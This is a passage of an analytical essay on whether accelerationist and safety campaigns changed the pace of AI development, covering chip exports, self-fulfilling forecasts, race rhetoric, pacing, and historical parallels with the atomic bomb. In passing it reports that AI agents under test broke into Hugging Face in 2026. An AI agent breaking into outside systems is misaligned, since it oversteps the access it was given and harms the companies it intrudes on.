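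Chip exports are the clearest case of one person's lobbying changing a federal decision. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. By May, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China, according to Lau and colleagues. But Huang was lobbying to win customers, and the sales conflicted with the tech right's wish to stay ahead of China.

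Even if lobbying won this approval, the approval has not changed the pace of AI development. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. The chips would have helped Chinese developers catch up, but that would have moved the frontier only if those developers had overtaken the Americans or scared them into going faster. With chips in short supply, the sales could even have slowed American companies by leaving them fewer chips to buy.

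### The laws nobody wrote

Accelerationists can reasonably reply that a list of vetoes and failed amendments includes only measures that somebody drafted. They can argue that their main achievement was keeping other regulation from being drafted at all, such as a licence requirement for every large training run or a legal cap on the size of runs. Blocking legislation is easier than passing it, and voting records don't show when a senator was too frightened to write a bill.

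The argument is sound as far as it goes. The expected effect of blocking a law is

p × d,

where p is how much the lobbying reduced the chance that the law would take effect, and d is how long the law would have held back the frontier. Take two invented cases. If lobbying cut the chance of a mild law by 50 percentage points, and that law would have cost two weeks, the expected gain is one week. If it cut the chance of a strict licensing law by only 5 points, but that law would have cost a year, the expected gain is about two and a half weeks. A strict law that was never likely could matter more than the famous veto.

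It is also the case with the least evidence, since nobody has a draft, a vote or a lawmaker's diary that would show an effect. Even without a super PAC, licensing would have faced the Senate's 60-vote rule, fear of China and opposition from most AI companies, so five points may be too high.

Estimating d is no easier, even for SB 1047, which has a written text. Regulators might have enforced it weakly, courts might have struck parts of it down, and companies might have complied at little cost. The people who described its effects at the time were trying to influence the vote. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead. Its supporters called it light-touch. If the supporters were right, the veto barely changed the pace of AI. Critics who cite the veto as proof that accelerationists sped AI up have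 to rely on Andreessen Horowitz's prediction.

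## Can predictions of fast progress bring it about?

Advocates could also speed up AI without changing any laws, by persuading investors, suppliers and researchers to expect fast progress. If enough of them act on that expectation, their money and work may produce that progress. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton named this kind of belief a self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and all withdraw their money.

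### When a shared forecast changes something

In an invented example, a chipmaker, a power company and an AI laboratory each have to spend $10 billion on a new data centre. Each gets back $15 billion if the other two also spend, and nothing if either holds back. If a company puts the chance that both others will spend at p, spending is worthwhile when

15p > 10,

so p has to be above two-thirds. If all three companies put it at 60 per cent, nobody builds. A forecast that they all trust could raise it to 70 per cent, and then they all build. The same forecast would change nothing if they had already put the chance at 90 per cent. It would also be useless if the finished data centre paid back less than it cost.

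Sociologists have studied how such forecasts spread. In the 1990s, Harro van Lente described how a promise turns into a requirement: researchers promise a result to win funding, funders and companies put it on their agendas, and other researchers then have to work towards it or risk falling behind. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, 2006) brings this work together. It argues that expectations guide research, attract investment and help people who have never met to divide up tasks. It also notes that early promises tend to be inflated, and that the disappointment afterwards can damage a field.

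According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Bareis and Katzenbach found that the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that this locks countries in, because investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves analyse Andreessen's Manifesto alongside one text from each of two rival camps. They conclude only that such stories could influence policy, and the texts alone cannot show more than that.

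Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of finance, describes a better-documented case in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). He uses the term performativity when people's use of a theory changes the thing it describes. His case is the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. When the formula appeared in 1973, market prices often differed considerably from the prices it gave. Traders began carrying printed sheets of the formula's prices and buying options that looked cheap by comparison, which pushed market prices towards the formula. By the mid-1980s the two matched very closely. The match worsened after the crash of October 1987 and never fully recovered.

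Prices are an easy case, because traders set them by trading. Engineers can't make a chip work by agreeing that it will.

Accelerationists call a fiction or belief that helps make itself real a "hyperstition", a term that Nick Land and his circle at the University of Warwick coined in the 1990s. Land later described hyperstition as "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component", and said that capitalism is especially sensitive to it because confidence moves markets. One of his examples was cyberspace, which the novelist William Gibson imagined before engineers built anything much like it. Land rarely tries to recruit anyone, but if he is right about hyperstition, a vivid enough prediction will attract recruits anyway.

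Hyperstition is a much weaker theory than its academic counterparts because it offers no way to tell in advance which fictions will come true. Believers can count the successes and forget the fictions that haven't come true, such as science fiction's cities on the Moon.

### How Moore's law became a timetable

Moore's law is the best-documented self-fulfilling forecast in technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the cheapest kind of chip had been doubling every year. *A Compact Model of Silicon-Based Nanowire Field Effect Transistor for Circuit Simulation* (2014) quotes his prediction that the number would reach 65,000 by 1975. That meant ten doublings from about 64. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

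Moore's law began as one engineer's extrapolation and became an industry plan in the early 1990s. *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (2021) traces the first American roadmap to a 1991 workshop, when Moore was technology chair of the Semiconductor Industry Association. The roadmap came out in 1992, and an international version ran from 1998 to 2013.

Chipmakers needed a plan because no company makes everything that goes into a chip. A new generation requires finer printing machines, purer materials and new design software at about the same time. A supplier delays everyone else if it is two years late, but has nobody to sell to if it is ready two years early. The roadmap listed the features that each generation would need, with dates, and marked the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. Suppliers could then spend money on a machine years before any customer ordered it.

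Moore came to describe his law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) connects this remark with the industry's roadmaps. Carver Mead, who did some of the early studies of the trend, called it a matter of "people's belief system", as quoted in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011).

Both men knew the industry from inside, so their testimony is good evidence that the forecast coordinated people, but it doesn't show how much sooner better chips arrived as a result. The number of components on a chip had been multiplying for 27 years before the first roadmap, and engineers believed in the trend partly because it kept holding. In the late 1990s chipmakers moved from a new generation every three years to one every two. This was faster than the roadmap had scheduled, so it had to be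 revised with earlier dates. Companies may have treated the schedule as a target to beat, or competition could have sped them up without any schedule.

### What the forecast couldn't move

Belief in the roadmap was no help against heat. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how many times it switches per second. For decades, when engineers shrank a transistor's dimensions by a factor of k, they could lower C and V by the same factor and raise f by it. Power per transistor then fell by k². Since k² times as many transistors fitted into the same area, the chip ran faster without getting hotter.

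But very small transistors leak current even when they are switched off, and lowering the voltage further makes the leakage worse. Once V stopped falling, the higher f used up the power saved by the smaller C, and each transistor used as much power as before. Packing in k² times as many would have produced k² times as much heat, which, with k at about 1.4, means heat would have doubled every generation. Clock speeds stalled around 2006 for this reason, as *A Universal Multi-Hierarchy Figure-of-Merit for On-Chip Computing and Communications* (2016) recounts. The 2001 roadmap had projected chips running at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but most processors on sale that year ran at about 3.

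Chipmakers kept adding transistors and used them to build several slower processors side by side. The roadmap's predictions were revised several times to match a slowing trend. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy but also says that it has begun to falter.

Cost was the other limit. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that each doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Shared belief probably helped to sustain research funding, but it couldn't stop each doubling from becoming more expensive. By the 2020s, only three companies were still competing to make the most advanced processors.

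### AI has forecasts but no roadmap

The chip roadmap coordinated suppliers because it contained quantities and dates. A supplier who read that chips would need a certain feature size in a certain year knew what to build. The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" argues that growth is good but doesn't give suppliers such targets. Accelerationist writing of this kind may raise people's general confidence, but it can't coordinate them as the roadmap did.

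AI's nearest equivalents are scaling laws, the measured relationships between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text. OpenAI researchers published an influential set in 2020, two years before e/acc began. Investors can use scaling laws to estimate how much improvement to expect from a larger training run, but not when customers will pay for that improvement.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work about as well as people, come with dates. In a report for the research organisation RAND, drafted mostly by language models, Sarma and colleagues warn that such forecasts can influence what they predict by attracting funding and talent. They also treat investment as evidence about the future, reasoning that investors are making informed bets with their own money. But if a forecast attracted some of that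 investment, the investment isn't independent confirmation of the forecast.

Many of the forecasters who predict the fastest progress also fear it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted superintelligence in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" and warned that it could be catastrophic. Without accelerationists, people would still have predicted fast progress, including some who hoped to slow it down.

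### The GPT-4 forecasting exercise

OpenAI tried to estimate how much its own publicity would speed up the field. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company says it worried about "acceleration risk", by which it meant competition that lowers safety standards, the spread of bad norms, and earlier arrival of advanced AI. It gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4.

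OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to assess how the timing of GPT-4's release, the publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the extra delay.

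The section on the forecasting exercise doesn't give the size of the predicted effects, so a reader can't tell whether the forecasters expected a quieter launch to slow AI development by a week or a year, or how much they disagreed. It also doesn't list the indicators, so some of the predicted benefit may have concerned safety standards rather than pace. OpenAI reported no measured outcome, and it couldn't have observed how a different launch would have gone. It called its approach to forecasting acceleration experimental.

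OpenAI had learned from earlier launches that keeping publicity quiet has limited effect on excitement when a model gives people new abilities they can easily try for themselves. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released with little fanfare as a "research preview", fits this pattern. If a quiet launch barely reduces excitement about a good product, loud advocacy probably doesn't add much either, though it should have more effect when there is nothing yet to try.

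A separate evaluation concluded that GPT-4 was most likely to have an international impact by raising demand for competing products abroad. On that account, a working model would spur foreign rivals, whatever Americans said about a race.

### Does talk of a race with China create the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, fears that talk of an American–Chinese race for global dominance through AI could bring one about. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he calls the race largely a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that people in the West increasingly use the race to justify "progress at all costs".

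An exaggerated belief about China's AI effort can help make itself true only if Americans act on it and the Chinese respond. Suppose the United States overestimates China's effort by 20 units and raises its own by half that amount, or 10 units. If China matches half of that increase, its effort rises by 5 units, which is a quarter of the original overestimate. If either country hardly responds, Chinese effort barely rises and the belief remains false.

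There is decent evidence that the American belief was exaggerated, at least in its strongest form. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's later work, points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that does want to build AGI, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) still found that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

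The best reply is that the rivalry is real even if the two countries describe their aims differently. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called AI "a strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The Lowy Institute describes Chinese laboratories as "doggedly in pursuit" of American ones. An American company that fears losing customers to a cheap Chinese model has reason to hurry even if no one in Beijing believes in superintelligence.

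The reply is largely right, but it answers a broader claim than the one Ó hÉigeartaigh makes. He denies that China is racing for a decisive and lasting advantage, which is consistent with China competing hard in an important technology. The difference matters for pace because a country in ordinary competition has reasons to go fast but also to stop when the returns are poor. But someone who believes that whoever reaches superintelligence first will dominate the world will spend almost anything to get there a month sooner.

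It is less clear whether Americans acted on the stronger belief, but industry lobbyists certainly used it. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments on the administration's AI Action Plan. It also repeats a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

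That is an exaggeration. Lawfare reports that supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws ran advertisements saying "we can't let China get the upper hand", but senators rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. Politicians have also used the race to justify opposite policies, so it probably doesn't explain either very well. Biden's officials cited it when they restricted chip sales to China, and Trump's advisers cited it when they argued for selling more American technology abroad. Rendall and colleagues take the looser export controls as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

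There is even less evidence of a Chinese response. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and Chinese countermeasures reinforce each other. But those countermeasures are responses to restrictions, and a country that can't buy advanced chips has a reason to develop its own even if nobody mentions a race. The closest thing to evidence that the rhetoric itself had an effect is an anecdote. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the administration published the Action Plan, whose opening line describes a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant there said the plan had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

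Sometimes an advance in AI led to more talk of a race, rather than the reverse. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model, and David Sacks promptly cited it as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order. American officials had also misjudged a rival during the Cold War, without any influence from accelerationists.

Accelerationists are only some of the people who describe AI development as a race between the United States and China. Amodei has warned about China overtaking the United States, and much of the thinking behind Biden's chip controls came from researchers worried about catastrophic risk. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) attributes the "cold war" framing largely to officials and policy experts who treat AI as a matter of national security. If talk of a race has sped up AI development,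 accelerationism is responsible for only part of that effect.

### What investors and recruits acted on

Aschenbrenner's is the clearest case of a forecast attracting money. After calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy, he started a hedge fund named after his essay. Transformer reports that it is said to manage more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. That sum is less than 1 per cent of what large technology companies were spending on AI. Buying existing shares also gives companies no new money directly, though higher share prices make it easier for them to raise more.

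Those large companies had more ordinary reasons to spend. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* cites the fit between AI and their existing cloud businesses, and providers' reports of more demand for AI than they could meet. Providers have an interest in reporting high demand. Some of the customers were also start-ups spending investors' money, so the demand rested partly on belief, though the customers were buying a product that already existed.

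A better test is whether investors funded bold ideas when there was no product, and they sometimes did. In 2024 Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion from Andreessen Horowitz and others with no product and no plans to sell one soon. Its investors were clearly betting on a distant future, but Sutskever had helped to build some of the field's most important systems, and his pitch was about safety. Extropic, the start-up of e/acc's founder, had raised less than 2 per cent of that sum in its early funding. Investors seem to have paid far more for a record of results than for accelerationist conviction, although a chip start-up is an imperfect comparison.

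Evidence about why people go into AI is mostly anecdotal. Verdon wanted to make engineers feel like heroes, and some may have joined AI companies as a result. Amodei was drawn in by progress he had already seen. The best broader evidence is a 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers, which Grace described in TIME. Nearly half of these researchers, though they worked on AI, thought high-level machine intelligence had at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

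## Can campaigns for and against speed backfire?

Many people who fear AI also work on it, and some critics and insiders think the fear itself helped speed AI up. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) says people who warn of human extinction are among the industry's biggest champions. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes Habryka of the forum LessWrong, who thinks his community played a substantial role in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He says it had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", but doesn't estimate the effect in months.

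Accelerationists face the reverse charge, that they are slowing AI down by making the public hostile to it. Both claims are easy to repeat because they are ironic, but they need the same support as any other claim about the pace of AI development. That means evidence that the campaign led someone to act differently, and an estimate of how soon the same thing would have happened anyway.

### Did the people who warned about AI speed it up?

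Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. According to Xataka, DeepMind found its first investor, Peter Thiel, at a conference in Yudkowsky's circle. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says Yudkowsky played a role in introducing the two. Few investors took artificial general intelligence seriously at the time, so replacing Thiel might have taken a while. If DeepMind's founders had a 25 per cent chance of finding another investor each year, they would probably have waited more than two years.

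A two-year delay at DeepMind wouldn't have delayed all of AI by two years, though. Researchers at the University of Toronto set off the boom in deep learning, the technique behind today's models, in 2012. A separate team at Google published the transformer, the design that most language models use, in 2017. Neither group depended on Thiel's money. DeepMind may have affected the pace more by alarming people, including OpenAI's founders, who wanted an alternative to it.

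Sam Altman gave the best-known testimony about Yudkowsky's influence in February 2023, when he tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the tweet, reproduced in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023), Altman credited him with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get money and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman ought to know why he started OpenAI, but he may have been teasing a prominent critic of companies like his by telling him he had caused what he fears. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had written that as far as he could remember they had never met. If so, any influence on Altman came through Yudkowsky's writing or through other people, which is harder to trace than a meeting.

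Without OpenAI, its researchers would have worked on AI somewhere else, and much of what they needed already existed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year and vast amounts of text were already digital. But it also says that only five companies have been able to afford a cutting-edge model, and that three of them have little to show for it. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, set the pace. Money and chips evidently weren't enough to reach the frontier, so the teams that formed around safety concerns may have been hard to replace.

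Anthropic is the best-documented case of a possible backfire. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* describes how safety researchers left OpenAI to found it and raised $580 million, about 40 times Extropic's early funding, mostly from rationalists and effective altruists who liked its safety-conscious pitch. But Dario Amodei had co-led OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, a record that would have attracted investors with no interest in safety. If he and his colleagues had stayed, they might have sped up OpenAI's work instead. Anthropic's founding sped up frontier AI development only if two competing laboratories got further than one larger one would have.

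### A training method and a few weeks

The dispute over one training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has produced a rarer kind of estimate, one in weeks. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Paul Christiano (2023) worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, partly as groundwork for safer AI. Companies then used it in ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude, according to *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023).

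A commenter on Christiano's post doubts that RLHF depended on any particular group. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. The commenter thinks Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something just as good. This is more convincing than most claims of inevitability because the commenter identifies a specific person who could have developed the method instead. DeepMind's use of RLHF is weaker evidence, since its researchers had worked on it with OpenAI's in 2017.

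*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects this kind of defence, calling it dangerous to think that advancing AI hardly matters if others would soon do the same work. It is right that a short speed-up still counts, and if a hundred researchers used the same excuse, their speed-ups could add up to a long one. But that argument is about how researchers should behave and doesn't show how long the speed-up would be.

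In another comment in the thread, the commenter supposes that ChatGPT raised AI investment by $10 billion, or 2 to 5 per cent of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, and guesses that this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. The guess falls below one week if the increase applied to only one year's investment. RLHF would account for only part of either figure. The $10 billion now looks low, given how much companies have spent since ChatGPT came out. With ten times as much extra investment and a proportional effect, AGI would arrive 10 to 20 weeks sooner, though each added billion probably speeds progress less than the one before.

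The founding of the laboratories could therefore have mattered more than the training method. A speed-up of several months is plausible, and better supported than any claim that e/acc created a leading laboratory. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* imagines a history in which Yudkowsky never talked to Altman or to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. It accepts that DeepMind and OpenAI accelerated progress, but argues that critics overlook the other effects of their early focus on safety.

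Nearly all of this happened before e/acc's first post in May 2022. An estimate of what accelerationists added should therefore count any earlier speed-up caused by safety advocates as part of the underlying momentum. The two movements are also linked, because e/acc began as a parody of effective altruism and might not exist without it.

### What is the public angry about?

Two thirds of Americans now think AI is moving too fast, with agreement across the political spectrum, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. The figure doesn't show why they think so. A person might give that answer because of an electricity bill, a lost job or something Andreessen wrote, though few voters are likely to have read him.

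Public anger about data centres seems to have come before widespread fear of uncontrolled AI. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that in mid-August 2026 people were "freaked out about data centers in a really big way". Fewer had noticed that in July, AI agents OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As that news spread, fear of uncontrolled AI merged with the existing anger. Sun had not been sure that opponents of data centres and AI safety campaigners would ever join up, because many on the left had seen the safety campaigners as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies.

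Sledge also reports soaring outrage over data centres and threats to jobs. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told him that the companies had underestimated how much people despise the data centres and AI systems that might automate their work "and maybe kill us all". The fear that AI could kill everyone comes more from people like Yudkowsky than from accelerationists.

Companies would have built most of the data centres without any accelerationists, because customers were paying for AI. Anger about the data centres is mainly a reaction to the industry's growth. Texas, for example, froze new grid connections because requests far exceeded the grid's capacity. The state would have had to ration electricity even if its voters had strongly supported AI.

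It is also unclear how much local resistance slows frontier AI development. A town that refuses a data centre causes a delay only if the company can't find another site in time. The Texas freeze affects computing power that companies had yet to connect, so it can't have held back models they had already trained. Accelerationists are also responsible only for the part of any delay that they provoked. If opposition eventually slowed AI by ten weeks and they provoked a tenth of that delay, their campaigning would have set AI back by one week.

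### The enemies accelerationists made themselves

The better evidence of a backfire comes from politics. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht (2026) argues that accelerationism has to moderate. In his view, the super PAC Leading the Future raised Alex Bores's profile by attacking him, brought him donations and led supporters of regulation to unite and spend more. Other politicians might conclude that fighting accelerationists is an easy way to get publicity and money. Bores later lost, which Leicht had acknowledged was possible.

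Leicht's larger argument is that delaying legislation could backfire on accelerationists. He thinks they and their opponents are deadlocked, with neither a ban on state AI laws nor substantial regulation. But as long as accelerationists deny that any law is necessary, they can't propose one of their own. If a serious accident or a dramatic poll then makes Congress act, lawmakers will use other people's drafts. Leicht expects this to hurt moderates most in the 2028 presidential primaries, when populists in both parties attack AI and moderates have no record on its risks to point to. He wants accelerationists to support a broader law in 2027 that includes outside oversight and help for workers.

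This is a sensible account of how a backfire could happen, but it is mostly a forecast, written to change its readers' strategy. It also implies that stalling has worked so far. Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, from May 2026, raises a similar concern about Trump's officials, who had played down catastrophic risks. It warns that once a danger became obvious, policymakers would panic and demand much stricter rules than they needed. By then, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had begun to change minds in Washington. That change was a response to the model's abilities, though earlier denials may have left officials less prepared for them.

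404 Media treats the damage as already done. But disappointment among Trump's technology backers would show only that he gave them less than they wanted, not that AI progressed more slowly. Trump's own words also fit poorly with 404 Media's account. In September, after the heads of the leading laboratories endorsed a slowdown, he called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. And if his administration has become more cautious, Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in explain the change at least as well as anger at e/acc does.

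### An accelerationist argument for going slower

If accidents are the main threat to fast progress, an accelerationist has a reason to prevent them. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Pacing here means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable systems improve. Slowing down for a few months now could prevent a disaster that would lead governments to stop development for years. *When a sector goes too fast, it loses support* (2026) makes a related point using Stewart Brand's picture of society as layers that change at different speeds and influence their neighbours. In this picture, an industry that gets too far ahead of slower layers, such as law and culture, can lose their support.

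Pacing saves time overall only if

q × L > c,

where q is how much it reduces the chance of a serious accident, L is how long such an accident would hold AI back, and c is how long the pacing itself does. Suppose pacing costs six weeks. If an accident would stop development for two years, pacing pays for itself by cutting the chance of one by about 6 percentage points. If an accident would cost only two months, the cut has to be about 70 points.

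Events in 2026 are closer to the small value of L. The Hugging Face break-in was serious and public, and the pause that Rodriguez describes in OpenAI's biggest training run lasted a few weeks. An accident that killed many people might stop development for much longer, but there is no case from which to estimate L.

Pacing may also fail to reduce the risk. The New Indian Express cites a model of a two-player race in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. The leader then loses time, and the accident may happen at the laggard instead. An agreement between them would be hard to check. Satellites could count missiles during the Cold War, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions. In ChinaTalk's discussion, the AI writer Nathan Lambert says that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a goal.

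The laboratories' motives matter too. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that their calls for pacing may be sincere, but thinks the extra time would also help them deal with the effects of their own rapid advances. If they would have slowed down anyway, an agreement to do so changes little. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that voluntary monitoring would restrain them when it became expensive. He argues that bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

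### The sign depends on the date

A movement can speed AI up for several years and still slow it down over a decade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accelerationists block a law and so put AI three months ahead by the start of 2028. The backlash then produces a stricter law that cuts the rate of progress by 20 per cent. The lead shrinks by a fifth of a month every month, so it is gone after 15 months. An analyst would find a gain of three months at the end of 2027, no net effect in April 2029, and a delay of almost two months by January 2030.

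A lead can also disappear without a backlash. Grace lists the argument that faster progress now might force slower progress later, as it would if developers used up the available chips and easy ideas sooner. Any estimate of Δ, the number of months gained, therefore has to specify a level of capability or a date. For accelerationism, the record runs only to late 2026, when the backlash Leicht described was still mostly a prediction and METR had just measured faster progress at Anthropic.

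The starting date matters as much in judging how safety advocates affected the pace of AI. An assessment that starts in 2010 includes Thiel's introduction to DeepMind and the founding of two leading laboratories, and could easily show that the advocates sped AI up. One that starts in 2023 treats those events as part of the baseline and covers mostly the advocates' campaigns for rules and restraint.

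## How much did rivalry speed up earlier technologies?

Accelerationism is only a few years old, so most of its effect, if any, may be yet to come. Older technology races are over, and historians have had decades to study them. In a few cases, planners recorded beforehand when they expected to succeed, and those dates give some idea of what would have happened without the race.

A rival can speed up a technology by threatening, or seeming to threaten, to finish first. Advocates can also speed it up by persuading people to hurry, and they often point to a rival to do so. To judge the effect of either, we need to know how fast the technology was already advancing, what changed, and how much sooner the result arrived.

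### A famous letter and a better report

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might use fission to build a bomb. Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium. According to *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush* (Blank, 2023), the committee recommended limited research in early 1940 and spent $6,000.

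The British did much more to get the American project moving. In July 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, received a draft report from Britain's MAUD Committee. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* says this helped the American effort "turn the corner". Roosevelt approved a serious programme that October, two years after receiving Einstein's letter but only three months after Bush received the report.

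Einstein was far more famous than anyone on the MAUD Committee, but the committee had worked out how much uranium a bomb needed and proposed a way of producing it. Like the later roadmaps for computer chips, its report gave quantities and dates that other people could plan around. The report wrongly dismissed plutonium and the electromagnetic method of separating uranium, both of which the Americans went on to use, and the first bomb took four years instead of the predicted two. But it persuaded officials that a bomb could be built in time to be used in the war.

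The report also had a persistent advocate in the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant, who flew to the United States in August 1941 to find out why the Uranium Committee had stalled. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* says he told the committee that a bomb would cost $25 million (it cost about $2 billion) and then lobbied Bush and other leading scientists. It calls his efforts the "catalyst" for the American project. The Department of Energy gives more of the credit to the report and says Bush began acting on it immediately. These accounts are hard to weigh against each other because both are adapted from the same official history.

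Oliphant's lobbying probably mattered, because being at war did not automatically create support for building a bomb. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, even Bush had been sceptical of "wild notions" about atomic weapons, and its *Moving Forward* (2014) says that his deputy, James Conant, had argued for shelving uranium research until the war was over. A country fighting for survival has good reason to put its physicists to work on radar instead. The fear of Germany dated from 1939, but by September 1941 there were also new British calculations, and Conant had changed his mind. He was now saying that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first".

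France had also fallen in June 1940, and Bush had built an organisation that could fund weapons research. Einstein's letter may have helped too, by leading to the committee that Bush took over. But Wellerstein argues in *If Einstein Had Never Been Born, Would We Still Have Nuclear Weapons?* that Einstein mattered less to the bomb than people think, and the slow progress in the two years after the letter supports this view.

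The German atomic programme was much weaker than the Americans feared. It never got beyond the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Americans had little reliable intelligence about it until late in the war, so they kept racing against it for another three years.

Nobody knows when the first atomic bomb would have been built without the war, but Britain's later programme offers a rough comparison. The Americans took less than four years from Roosevelt's decision to their first test in July 1945. Britain took nearly six, from its decision in January 1947 to its test in October 1952, even though its scientists already knew the design worked and some had helped build it. Wartime urgency therefore probably saved a couple of years of construction. It also brought forward the decision to start, since a peacetime government would hardly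 have spent $2 billion on an unproven weapon in 1941. A total gain of several years seems likely, though historians are much less certain about its size than about the Americans' motives.

### What the spies saved

The American programme also sped up the Soviet one. Soviet intelligence probably first learned of the atomic bomb from British discussions of the MAUD report, according to the Department of Energy, and spies later passed on details of the design. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki.

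The historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard account of the Soviet bomb project, estimates that espionage saved it one to two years, which is a common estimate. The dates make this plausible. Soviet scientists were also working on a better design of their own, which they tested in September 1951, two years after the bomb they copied from stolen plans. Without those plans, their own design might have been their first bomb. It might also have come later, because they learned a lot from building the copy, or earlier, because everyone would have been working on it.

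Even with the stolen plans, the first Soviet reactor and bomb had to wait for enough uranium, because Soviet mines produced very little at first. If uranium set the schedule, doing some of the design work that espionage saved would not have delayed the test. The estimate of one to two years is still among the better ones in the history of technology, because it rests on a particular body of information and a second design to compare it with.

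### Sputnik, the missile gap and Apollo

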